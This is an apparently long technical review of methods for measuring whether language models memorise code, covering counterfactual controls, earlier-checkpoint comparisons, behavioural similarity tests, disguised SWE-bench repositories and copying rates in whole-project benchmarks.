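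The same thing happens with code. If 50 projects contain the same function, a model trained without one copy still trains on the other 49, so the function's counterfactual memorisation is close to zero even if the model can reproduce it verbatim.

Retraining is unaffordable for large models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the 32-billion-parameter version of its open model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. Four hundred such runs would cost $1.1 billion, and retraining once for each of 5,000 functions would cost almost $14 billion. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) did retrain once per example, but for only 50 examples and with a model of 124 million parameters.

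A design that needs less training splits the data in half and trains one model on each half, so that each model is the control for the other's data. *TRAP* (2026) points out that the estimate from one such pair is noisy, and that it is unbiased only if both models go through the same training. Studies of code usually use an existing model as the control, which requires no extra training. This may be a single fixed model for all the examples, or an earlier checkpoint, which is a copy of the tested model saved before it trained on the code.

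### One fixed control

In 2024, Pappu and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a fixed control to find out at which stage of training a code-completion model memorises its data. Their main model, Gemini Nano-1, has 1.8 billion parameters and is very weak by 2026 standards, so the method is of more lasting interest than the memorisation rates.

A larger model, Gemini Ultra, wrote 6,554 Python programs that use an invented cryptography library called `legitimate_crypto`. Because the library doesn't exist, the models couldn't have learned about it in earlier training. In just over half of the programs, the target was a randomly chosen line. The tested model received the code before and after the target in the fill-in-the-middle format and wrote up to 64 tokens by greedy decoding.

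Pappu and colleagues removed the lines that were easiest to guess. They dropped targets under 10 tokens and any target whose edit distance from some part of the prompt was below 0.5, where 0 is an exact copy. In one such case, the target handled a private key and a line below the gap did the same for a public key in nearly the same words, so a model could have copied that line and changed one word.

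A remaining target counted as memorised if the tested model's output came within a distance of 0.1 of it and the control's didn't. The control had trained on other Python code but not on the invented programs.

The results depended heavily on how the programs entered training. In direct fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from people's ratings, and its scores guide the main model's training. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains the main model directly on the ratings.

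| How the programs entered training | Tested model | Memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% |
| Through the reward model | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% |
| As prompts during reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | under 0.5% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% |

A reward model passes on only a score, which contains very little information about any one program's wording. That probably explains the low figure in the second row.

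Pappu and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning removes what a model has memorised. Of 319 targets that one model had memorised in fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% were still memorised afterwards. They write in the abstract that most such examples remain memorised, which these figures don't support. A separate test on invented file paths containing people's names fits the claim better. The model reproduced those paths in 54.8% of cases before reinforcement learning, and in 54.8%, 46.8% or 12.6% afterwards, depending on how strongly the training penalised changes to the model.

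Good guessing is unlikely to explain the 17.6%, because the control was better at coding than the fine-tuned model. On a standard test, the control filled 70.8% of single-line gaps correctly and the fine-tuned model filled 51.2%, so greater skill is probably not why the fine-tuned model wrote lines that the control couldn't. The comparison is more likely to undercount recall than to overcount it, because the control may have guessed some lines that the fine-tuned model recalled. However, the 17.6% doesn't show how much a model would recall after ordinary pretraining, because the fine-tuned model went through the data 18 times.

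### An earlier checkpoint as the control

In June 2026, Meeus and colleagues at Meta applied the comparison to whole functions and to larger models trained in the ordinary way. They prompted the models with each function's signature and some of the code before it.

Their main subject was OLMo-3, whose developers release the training data and the intermediate checkpoints. After pretraining, OLMo-3 is trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material in a stage called midtraining. The control was the last checkpoint before midtraining, and the tested model was a checkpoint from after it. The functions came from two collections in the midtraining data. CraneCode is a filtered and rewritten set of Python code, and Stack-Edu contains code in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. Most test sets contained 5,000 functions.

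The study also covered two older models. StarCoder (15 billion parameters) is StarCoderBase with further training on Python, so StarCoderBase was its control. The control for CrystalCoder (7 billion parameters) was an earlier checkpoint.

CraneCode is the collection mentioned earlier, on which the larger OLMo-3 model produced near-verbatim matches for 1.6% of functions after midtraining and 1.2% before. Yet Meeus and colleagues report that 0.5% were counterfactually memorised, not 0.4%. The reason is that they count functions one by one. A function qualifies if the later model matches it and the control doesn't, and a few functions go the other way. The percentages imply roughly these numbers:

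| | Control matched | Control didn't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later model matched | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Later model didn't match | 5 | 4,915 | 4,920 |
| Total | 60 | 4,940 | 5,000 |

The 25 functions in the first row make up the 0.5%. Subtracting 60 from 80 gives 20, or 0.4%, because it also subtracts the five functions that only the control matched. The published percentages are rounded, so the actual number that only the control matched could be anywhere from zero to about a dozen.

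Training on a function shouldn't make a model worse at writing it, so those five losses presumably come from incidental changes during midtraining. A small change in one token's probability can make greedy decoding produce a different completion, or move a score from just above the cut-off to just below it. Incidental changes should create matches too. If they create about as many as they destroy, around five of the 25 gains aren't due to memorisation. The full 25 are useful as a list of functions to inspect, but the difference of 20 is a better estimate of how many matches the later training caused.

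### Comparing what the code does

To catch logic that a model had rewritten, Meeus and colleagues ran both versions of a function on the same inputs, as mentioned earlier. The score is the share of inputs on which the results agree:

similarity(x, y) = (1/N) × Σₖ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(y, Iₖ)]

Here x is the original function, y the rewrite, and N the number of inputs. Each input Iₖ includes the function's arguments and anything else the function reads, such as a file or a setting. Exec is everything an observer could record when the function runs: the value it returns, errors, printed text, changes to stored data and calls to other services. The bracket equals 1 if the records for x and y are identical and 0 otherwise. The version of `late_fee` that multiplies instead of looping would score 1.

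Real functions are hard to run in isolation because they rely on other files, databases or websites. Meeus and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, build stand-ins for the missing parts and design ten inputs per function. They accepted a result only if the original function ran on at least eight inputs, produced at least two different outcomes, and executed at least 80% of its lines. The agent produced usable results for 90.2% of the CraneCode functions. A simpler procedure, in which the same model wrote the supporting code and had one chance to correct it, produced usable results for 12.8%.

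To count as memorised in behaviour only, a function had to meet three conditions:

- the later model's version scored at least 0.8 on behaviour;
- its text was not a near-verbatim match, with a BLEU score below 0.75;
- the control's version scored below 0.8 on behaviour.

The clearest example is the function with fixed values for particular cities, which calculates a salesperson's commission in Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv at rates that depend on the amount sold. The prompt contained only the signature, which mentions a city and a sales volume. The later model wrote the same three Bulgarian cities and a table of rates that gave the original's answer on 80% of the inputs. The control made up flat rates for American cities. Programming skill can't explain how the later model chose the same cities, because the signature doesn't name them.

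Across all the models and sets, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met the three conditions. The results for the larger OLMo-3 model varied by language:

| Set | Later model matched in behaviour | Matched only after midtraining, and not in text |
|---|---|---|
| Python (CraneCode) | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Java | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Go | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| C | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Rust | 8.0% | 3.4% |

Tests that compare text and tests that compare behaviour mostly flag different functions. For the larger OLMo-3 model, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions flagged for their behaviour, and 66.9% of the functions flagged for their text didn't behave like the original.

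A model can reproduce memorised code and still fail the behavioural test, so that second figure doesn't mean that two thirds of the textual matches were false alarms. In one example, the original function requests book ratings from Goodreads and contains a secret access key. The later model wrote almost the same function, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but put a variable name where the key had been. The two versions never behaved identically, so the behavioural score was zero, though the model had plainly reproduced the web address and the layout of the request. A single wrong constant can also reduce the behavioural score of an otherwise perfect copy to zero.

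#### How many of the matches are incidental

The C results suggest that incidental changes are a much larger problem for the behavioural test than for the textual one. The control matched 6.3% of the C functions in behaviour and the later model 8.1%, a difference of 1.8 points. But at least 3.4% matched only after midtraining, so at least 1.6% must have matched only before it.

If incidental gains are about as common as incidental losses, nearly half of the 3.4% would not come from remembering the function. Some of this instability may come from the measurement. When Meeus and colleagues repeated the scoring of the CraneCode functions with other coding agents, the highest correlation between any two agents was 0.79, so a function near the cut-off could easily pass with one agent and fail with another.

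#### Cheaper judges

The agent needed about two minutes for a Python function and more than four for one in Rust. Meeus and colleagues tested whether a language model could tell if the two functions do the same thing just by reading them. The best combination of model and prompt, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 68% of the behavioural matches on CraneCode while wrongly flagging 1% of the other functions. Text measures found 26% to 29% at the same false-alarm rate.

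Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many mistakes when true matches are rare. Only 89 of the 4,510 CraneCode functions with a usable result were behavioural matches. The judge would find about 61 of them and wrongly flag about 44 other functions, so about 42% of its flags would be mistakes. On the other sets, where the judge was an open Llama model, the best prompt found only 26% to 41% of the matches. Such a judge is useful for narrowing down a large codebase before running the code, but not for a final verdict.

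### Larger models and repeated code

The smaller OLMo-3 model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on the same data as the larger one and memorised less of it. Between 0.7% and 2.8% of its functions matched in behaviour only, compared with 1.0% to 3.4% for the larger model. The rates for StarCoder and CrystalCoder were 0.3% to 0.5%. Meeus and colleagues suggest that these older models may write fewer working functions. A model must be good enough at coding to reproduce the same logic in different code, so differences in behavioural rates between models partly reflect differences in coding skill.

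Repetition in the training data also mattered. Python functions that the larger model reproduced in text had an average of 4.8 near-duplicates with similar wording, compared with 0.2 for functions it reproduced in neither text nor behaviour. Functions it reproduced only in behaviour had few duplicates with similar wording, but an average of 83 with similar logic and different text, compared with 14 for functions it reproduced in neither way.

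Zhang and colleagues' definition of "memorised" involves removing a single function from the training data. Here that would leave the other 83 in place, and the model might well reproduce the missing function's logic anyway. The earlier checkpoint lacked the whole midtraining collection, so the comparison measures what the model learned from all the versions together, not whether it remembers the particular function in the test.

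Some of the published examples are probably common exercises. Meeus and colleagues instructed their filter to exclude Advent of Code, a yearly series of programming puzzles, but one of their Rust examples works the same way as a puzzle from the 2016 series. It combines a key with a number, computes a code called an MD5 hash, and checks whether the hash begins with five zeros. A Python example sets speeding fines and lets drivers go 5 faster on their birthday, as in a familiar beginners' exercise. Many people have published solutions to both.

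A company worried about a pricing formula that exists in only one file should not take 3.4% as its risk, because code with no duplicates is probably memorised less often. Meeus and colleagues don't report a separate rate for such code.

### When the later checkpoint is a better programmer

An earlier checkpoint is a good control only if the model hasn't become better at coding since then. Ettinger and colleagues chose OLMo-3's midtraining data to improve the model at code, mathematics and answering questions. The later checkpoint may therefore write a function that the earlier one couldn't because its coding has improved, rather than because it memorised the function.

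One of the Go examples could easily be such a case. The function limits how many requests a program accepts, using a standard method called the leaky bucket. The control got the logic wrong and the later model got it right. A model that was better at programming would also get it right, without having seen this function. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They reduce it by the way they select functions and by leaving any description out of the prompt. Both precautions work well for the Bulgarian commission rates, but much less well for a textbook technique.

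Some of the textual matches may also come from learned style. In several CraneCode examples, the original and the later model's version both open with a description in the same layout, with headings for the arguments and the returned value, while the control wrote no description. The description counts towards the BLEU score, so a model that has learned how CraneCode functions usually look will score higher on all of them, much as familiarity with a repository raises scores on a single project.

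Other features of the controls make the rates too low. Stack-Edu was also part of OLMo-3's pretraining data, so the control had already trained on that code. Similarly, StarCoderBase had already trained on StarCoder's Python data. In both cases the comparison measures only what the model gained from seeing the code again. CraneCode gives the cleanest OLMo-3 result, though the originals of its rewritten functions may be in the pretraining data.

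#### Subtracting general improvement

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, offer a way to remove general improvement from the comparison. They borrow a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in score on code the model trained on) − (change in score on similar code it didn't train on)

The near-verbatim rate on CraneCode rose from 1.2% to 1.6%. Suppose the rate on comparable Python that neither checkpoint had trained on rose from 1.0% to 1.2%. General improvement would then account for 0.2 points of the CraneCode increase, and exposure to the functions for the other 0.2.

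The method assumes that, without the exposure, both groups would have improved by the same amount. It also gives an average for a group of functions, so it can't show whether the model memorised any one of them. Lesci and colleagues applied it to the probabilities that the Pythia family of open models assigned to training text, and found stronger and longer-lasting memorisation in the larger models. Meeus and colleagues report no such comparison with code the model wasn't trained on.

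A better control for OLMo-3 would be to repeat midtraining without a random half of the test functions and their duplicates, then compare the result with the original model. Both models would have trained on nearly the same code, so the difference between them would mostly reflect memory. This wouldn't be very expensive. Ettinger and colleagues write that midtraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about a day and a half on their cluster, with two runs in parallel, which comes to about $74,000 at their rental price.

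### Substitutes for closed models

Only OpenAI and Anthropic could run these comparisons on GPT and Claude, since outsiders have no access to earlier checkpoints. Outsiders can compare one closed model with another on the same tasks, as Ding and colleagues did, or compare one model's results across benchmarks, as Liang and colleagues did. Both comparisons leave many other differences uncontrolled. Two further methods require only the model under test.

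#### Comparing with other openings

Tiwari and colleagues' method asks whether a passage is probable only after its own opening or after almost any opening. If p is the real opening and s the text that follows it, they calculate

P(s | p) / P(s)

The ratio's denominator is the average probability of s after openings drawn at random from the training data. "John Doe" might be a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it is a common placeholder name and would be fairly likely after many other openings, so the ratio stays low. In tests on the training data of two families of open models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier methods would label as memorised were common text like this. On 50 names from Wikipedia articles, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation.

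Tiwari and colleagues' method has a serious weakness when applied to deleted functions. The body of `due_date` is far more probable in its own file than in a random one, because its own file contains `LOAN_DAYS` and the calls to the function. The ratio would therefore be high even for a model that had never seen the program. The method can filter out stock phrases, but it can't separate recall from good inference from the surrounding context. It also requires the model's probability for a text the tester chooses, and samples of the training data, which the developers of closed models rarely provide.

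#### Making small changes to the prompt

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, test for memorisation using only the model's answers. They change the prompt by increasing amounts, always too slight to affect how a person would respond, and compare each answer with the reference solution. The sensitivity score is the largest drop in quality from one level of change to the next. They reason that quality should fall gradually if the model understands the problem, but suddenly if it has memorised the answer, because recall depends on the exact prompt.

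The study tested eight open coding models on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder's result on APPS, a set of programming problems, fits the idea well. The model had sensitivity scores of up to 0.8 on APPS, which was part of its training data.

Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can also mean that the model doesn't understand the problem well enough to cope with a change. Low scores are just as hard to interpret. The models scored only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, an old collection of Java bugs, and they suggest that the models may be generalising there rather than memorising. However, Ramos and colleagues found that an older model could reproduce 12 lines of a Defects4J fix, including the comments. A model that has memorised a text that well might score low because it can continue the text correctly despite a few changes to the prompt.

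Jiang and colleagues' detector, described earlier, relies on the opposite assumption, that a model will keep producing a memorised continuation when the code before it changes. Both assumptions could hold if changing the prompt disrupts recall of weakly memorised code but not of strongly memorised code. In that case, sensitivity to prompt changes alone can't show whether a closed model remembers a function. The method would first need testing on open models with a proper control, using the same kinds of function and the same prompt changes.

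## What happens when a familiar repository is disguised?

Another way to test a closed model is to disguise a whole repository by renaming its files and functions, or rearranging its code, without changing what the program does. If the model relies on remembering the project, the disguise should make it worse at fixing old bugs but make little difference on bugs that are newer than the model and come from projects it doesn't know well. The tester needs the newer bugs for comparison, because worse results on old bugs could simply mean that disguised code is harder to work with.

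Chen, Yang and colleagues made this comparison in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, the study in which they interviewed models and found widespread signs of recall on SWE-bench Verified.

### Four changes to the same repository

The disguise has four parts:

1. A language model rewords the issue, and another checks that the new version keeps every requirement.
2. A translation program renames the project's files, modules, classes and functions.
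3. A program shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, wherever Python allows it.
4. A coding agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

The renaming works word by word. Django has a class called `QuerySet`, which represents a database query. The program splits the name into `Query` and `Set` and replaces them with `Ledger` and `Suite`, so the agent sees `LedgerSuite`. It also replaces `Query` with `Ledger` in other names. Names from Python or outside libraries stay the same. The files on disk also keep their real names, because the program translates everything the agent reads and translates its commands and edits back.

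Chen and colleagues had reviewers inspect 100 random tasks for each kind of change, to confirm that the problem was the same and the information was equivalent. For reordered and rewritten code, they also ran the project's tests. Tests that had passed before had to pass again, and the tests for the bug had to keep failing. The renaming depends instead on the translator, which converts back only names it has already shown the agent. An agent that correctly guessed a name it hadn't yet seen might therefore write code that fails.

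Only the code that the gold patch affects was reordered and rewritten, to save money. The rest of the repository kept its familiar form, so these two changes could have larger effects if applied everywhere.

### The fall on old issues

Four models worked on the tasks through mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands in a repository. None of them is among the strongest models today. Each result for the disguised repositories is an average over three differently disguised copies of every task.

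| Share of tasks solved | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | – |
| Names changed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | – |
| Code reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | – |
| Code rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | – |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |

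The full disguise lowered the success rate by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming accounted for most of the drop, and for all of it in DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

Gemini's fall was the largest, but its result isn't comparable with those of the other three models. They attempted all 500 tasks, while Gemini attempted only the 300 with the strongest signs of recall in the interviews. Chen and colleagues report only the overall rates, though they could have tested memory more directly by checking whether the other three models lost more on tasks they seemed to remember.

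The agents also took about twice as many actions per task in disguised repositories. GPT-5.4-mini went from 11 to 20, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 46 to 100. The agents used more than 80% of the extra actions to find and understand code, and the rest to edit and test it.

In one Django task, for example, the bug was that Django overwrote users' own `get_FOO_display()` methods. In the original repository, the agent searched for similar names in `django/db/models/`, found the faulty line and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, the corresponding name was `render_%s_label` and the file was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`. The agent submitted the same patch but needed 217 actions, close to the limit of 250. It could still work out the fix, but it could no longer find the right place quickly. That looks more like a loss of repository familiarity than of instance-specific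 memorisation.

### Harder to recognise or harder to read?

Any programmer can guess roughly what a class called `QuerySet` does, while the name `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. Renaming therefore removes useful information as well as familiar cues, and may also mislead. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced informative names with placeholders and then with names from unrelated code. The models they tested generally did worse at each step, and their descriptions of the code drifted towards what the misleading names suggested.

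People don't always do worse when code is disguised. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares models with 50 computer science students who had to predict the output of short functions. Meaningless names lowered the beginners' accuracy from 34% to 27%, but the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40% to 44%. These groups were small, and without good names, tracing a function of under 15 lines is much easier than finding one faulty line in Django.

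Scores on SWE-bench can also fall for reasons other than memorisation. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) routed a project's imports through chains of extra files, placed decoys near the faulty file and moved constants into separate files. The average success rate of eight models on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. This fall is larger than most in Chen and colleagues' study, but *RepoMirage* attributes it to weak reasoning across files. The changes made the code harder to follow, so scores could have fallen even if the models had memorised nothing.

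### How much the newer issues settle

To answer this objection, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark, all created after the model's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. If the disguise simply made code harder to work with, the rate should have fallen here too.

But 19 successes are too few to show that the disguise was harmless. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini's successes fell by about 24% when the repositories were disguised. The same percentage drop on the newer issues would be four or five tasks. Suppose the model solved five tasks only in their original form and five only in disguise. The 95% range for the true change would then be about six tasks in either direction. The result is good evidence against a fall of 11 percentage points, which would be 12 tasks, but it's compatible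 with the loss of a quarter of the successes. Chen and colleagues didn't run this control on the other three models.

The number of actions is more informative because it doesn't depend on a handful of successes. It rose by 8% on the newer issues and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified, which would be expected if the agent had lost familiar cues only on the older tasks. However, the newer issues come from a different benchmark, whose projects may simply be easier to search.

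New issues from Django and the other SWE-bench projects would make a better control. If the disguise lowered performance on these as much as on the old issues, memory of particular fixes couldn't be the cause, and the likely explanations would be familiarity with the project or the loss of meaningful names. If it lowered performance only on the old issues, memory of particular fixes would be the better explanation.

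#### Java bugs with synonyms

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, but disguised the code less heavily. They replaced names with synonyms, so that `add` might become `sum`, and restructured loops and conditions. The new names keep most of the original meaning, which weakens the objection that the code has become harder to read.

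On Defects4J, the old collection of Java bugs, all seven models did worse on the altered code, by 4 to 16 percentage points. On GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023, the researchers tested three models whose training data ends around then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did no worse on the altered code, while GPT-4o-mini fell by 8.7 points. These results come from only 37, 17 and 15 bugs respectively, so they have the same weakness as the SWE-rebench control.

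The drops on Defects4J are probably too large as well. De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code. Some of those fixes were lucky, so a second round of attempts would succeed less often even on unchanged code. This matters most for weak models such as StarCoder2, which fell from 13.9% to 6.1%. Testing the models a second time on the original code would have measured the effect.

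Renaming alone rarely hurt the models in De Koning and colleagues' study, although it was the most damaging change in Chen and colleagues'. One reason may be that De Koning and colleagues used synonyms as the new names. Another may be that they gave each model the faulty function, so the model didn't have to search for it. Both results make sense if familiar names mainly help a model find the right code.

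### Renaming when the training data is known

The most careful test of renaming uses TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave so that a program can check the design for errors. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in 111 TLA+ tasks with random strings. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 28% to 18%, which many researchers would take as a sign of memorisation.

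Most of the fall came from the grading, which in 78 of the tasks required names that the description never mentioned. A model could sometimes guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not its replacement, `Octvcq`. When Bisharat and colleagues graded 90 of the tasks by behaviour instead, Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 38.4% to 35.3%, which could be chance, and GPT-5 didn't fall at all. SWE-bench's hidden tests also call code by name, so disguising a repository could make a correct fix fail if the fix has to add a function whose name was previously easy to guess.

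They then trained two copies of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each on a different half of the tasks. Renaming lowered success by 4.9 points on tasks a copy had never seen, where memory of the task can't be the cause. It lowered success by a further 3.3 points on tasks the copy had seen, though the margin of error includes zero. For a second model, Gemma 4 31B, the corresponding figures were 1.3 and 3.6 points, and neither was clearly above zero. Random strings are a harsher disguise than names like `LedgerSuite`, but these results show that success can fall by several points without memorisation.

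The probabilities that the models assigned to the human-written solutions gave a clearer result. Training on a task made its solution more probable, and renaming removed only about half of that gain. Good performance in a disguised repository can therefore still depend partly on memory.

### Looking for memory directly

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs to programs so that the published answers were wrong, then asked models to predict the outputs. A model confused by new names could make any mistake, whereas one that relied on memory would tend to give the old answer. On a set of 96 programming-contest solutions, Llama 4 Maverick gave the old answer for nine with the original names, five with names that were hard to tell apart and three with misleading names. The numbers are small, but they are better evidence that names trigger recall than a fall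 in accuracy would be.

A function-reproduction test also measures memory directly, but it gives the model the right file and marks where the missing function belongs. It therefore doesn't measure the advantage of knowing where to look, which seems to be much of what disguising a repository removes. Nor does it measure whether memory helps a model solve tasks. Disguising a repository does measure a change in how often the model succeeds, but doesn't show what the model had remembered.

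### Masking a function in a renamed file

A tester could combine the two methods by deleting a function from both the original file and a renamed copy. A disguised version of the library file that held `check_card`, with its limit of 7.35 on fines and its joke about a hungry till, might contain:

```python
class HireError(Exception):
    pass

# (missing function: check_badge)

def hand_out(parcel, badge, today):
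    check_badge(badge, today)
    parcel.back_by = return_day(parcel.sort, today)
```

If the model still writes the limit of 7.35 and the joke about the till in the disguised file, its memory of the function doesn't depend on the familiar names. If it writes them only in the original file, the names probably triggered the recall. It might also write `card` where the disguised file has `badge`, which would suggest it recognised the source.

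A recovered name is weaker evidence of memorisation than the joke, because a model may infer a sensible name from what the code does. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, tested this on 20 functions written for the study, which no model could have memorised. The models saw versions without the original names and suggested new ones. Their suggestions were closer to the originals than chance, and scrambling the placeholder names made almost no difference.

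The tester should replace the names in both versions with the same placeholders before comparing them, so that the new names don't affect the score. The tester should also score the arbitrary details separately and compare behaviour as well as text, as Meeus and colleagues did. Then the tester should repeat the procedure on functions written after the model's release. If the disguise lowers the scores on those functions too, that much of the fall on the familiar repository isn't due to memory.

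Such a test would need many functions. Meeus and colleagues attribute near-verbatim rates of at most 1.0% to memorisation, so a sample of 500 would contain at most about five remembered functions, too few to measure how many the model no longer reproduces under the disguise. A tester could start with functions the model has already reproduced, but would then have to run the original prompt again to allow for lucky matches. With an open model, it would be better to compare the probabilities it assigns to the original code with and without the disguise, since these give a result for every function.

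In the closest published experiment, Bisharat and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 the first 40% of each TLA+ file, along with its repository and path, and asked it to continue. It matched at least 50 consecutive tokens in 46 of the 111 files, but also in 25 of the renamed copies, which had never been published. Much of the matching text must therefore have been either boilerplate or remembered structure with the new names filled in. To tell these apart, a tester would need files the model had never seen under any names.

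## Do models reproduce remembered code when they solve whole tasks?

Outside a function-reproduction test, models aren't asked for the original code, so a model that could recall a solution may still write its own. Researchers therefore compare the code models write while solving whole tasks with the human version. Some models copy long stretches of public code, but it is much less clear how much this raises their scores.

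### Rebuilding a project from its description

Ding and colleagues published a large comparison of this kind in October 2026. Their benchmark, E2E-SWE, has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages, each built around a public GitHub project. Half of the projects have more than about 7,400 lines of code. An agent receives a written specification and an empty folder, and has four hours to write a working project without internet access. The project then has to pass every one of a set of new hidden tests, which engineers wrote to check only what a user of the software could observe.

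Copying is easier to recognise when an agent writes a whole project from a specification than in a function-reproduction test, because there is no surrounding file to imitate. The specification must define the behaviour that the tests check, but it leaves helper functions and code layout to the agent, so two programmers working from it separately should produce quite different projects.

Ding and colleagues scored each project by 12-gram containment, the share of its 12-token sequences that also occur in the original. They measured containment in one run per model but averaged success rates over four runs.

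| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Six other models | 11.7% to 51.8% | 11% to 32% | 0 | 0 |

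Shared idioms and the wording of the specification can't explain the highest figures, because eight models worked from the same specifications and never exceeded 34% containment. Programming skill can't explain them either, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved almost as many tasks as Claude Fable 5, and its closest match to any original was 14%. The eight models aren't proper controls, since they may have trained on the same projects. But any code they remembered would raise their containment, so the true baseline for independent work is probably below 34%.

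Containment is measured as a share of the generated code, and the models usually wrote much less code than the original project contains, so a containment of 98% doesn't mean that the model reproduced 98% of the project.

The differences within the Claude family are hard to explain from outside. Size may explain the difference between Sonnet and Opus, since Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line and probably the smaller model, and the larger OLMo-3 model memorised more than the smaller one in Meeus and colleagues' study. Size is a less obvious explanation for the change from Opus 4.6, which never exceeded 50%, to Opus 4.8, which exceeded it on 24 tasks. The training data may have changed, or the newer model may be more likely to write out code it has memorised. Opus 4.8 also produced about four times as many reasoning tokens per task. E2E-SWE measures what a model writes when it is free to choose,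 so a zero in the table doesn't prove that the model couldn't have reproduced the code on request.

### Did the copying help?

For the three models that copied most, Ding and colleagues compared the success rate on tasks above 50% containment with the rate on all other tasks. Claude Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower on the high-overlap tasks, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. They conclude that substantial overlap by no means guarantees success.

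A complete and accurate copy of the original should pass, so these models must often have copied incompletely or with mistakes. One missing feature is enough to fail a task. A model may also remember a different version of the project from the one the engineers used to write the tests.

The three differences are too uncertain to show whether copying helps. Each high-overlap group contains only 24 to 30 tasks, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 20 points in either direction. The groups may also differ in difficulty. If the high-overlap tasks were unusually hard, recall might have raised Claude Fable 5's score on them from 40% to 65% without the comparison showing any benefit. A fairer check would be GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same 30 tasks, since that model copied very little anywhere, but Ding and colleagues don't report it.

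These tasks can have only a limited effect on the overall scores. Leaving them out would change Claude Fable 5's score by about 0.1 points and lower Opus 5's by about 1.3 and Opus 4.8's by about 0.7. Leaving them out wouldn't remove every effect of memory, because remembered logic in different wording doesn't count as overlap.

### Moderate similarity to a human patch

*SWE Atlas* (Scale AI, May 2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion from tasks in which agents change existing projects. The benchmark includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does. The human patches for these tasks come from merged pull requests, so models may have trained on them.

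In Claude Opus 4.6's successful patches, the added lines had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.51 to those in the human patches. For GPT-5.4, the average was 0.35. The researchers call the results "inconsistent with verbatim memorization of the gold patch".

An average can't support that conclusion. The researchers point out that copying would appear as a cluster of patches with similarity near 1.0, but they publish only averages. If 30% of Opus 4.6's patches were perfect copies and the rest had a similarity of 0.30, the average would still be 0.51. Ding and colleagues' counts of tasks above 50% and 75% are more useful because they would reveal such a cluster.

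The averages are also hard to interpret as evidence for or against memorisation, because nobody knows how similar two independent solutions would be. Some of the similarity has nothing to do with memory. Refactoring often means moving existing code, and two programmers who move the same function will add many of the same lines. In 64% of the tasks, the instructions also specify the interface that the new code must have.

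For 90 further tasks, in which the agent writes tests for existing code, the average similarity was between 0.08 and 0.11. With averages that low, at most 11% of the patches could be exact copies, even if all the others shared no lines with the human version. The paper says that the refactoring patches come from public pull requests, but it does not say this of the reference tests. If engineers wrote those tests specially for the benchmark, no model could have memorised them, and we would expect low similarity.

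The reassuring conclusion is probably right for Opus 4.6, whose containment in E2E-SWE never exceeded 33%. But it shouldn't be extended to Anthropic's later models, three of which copied far more.

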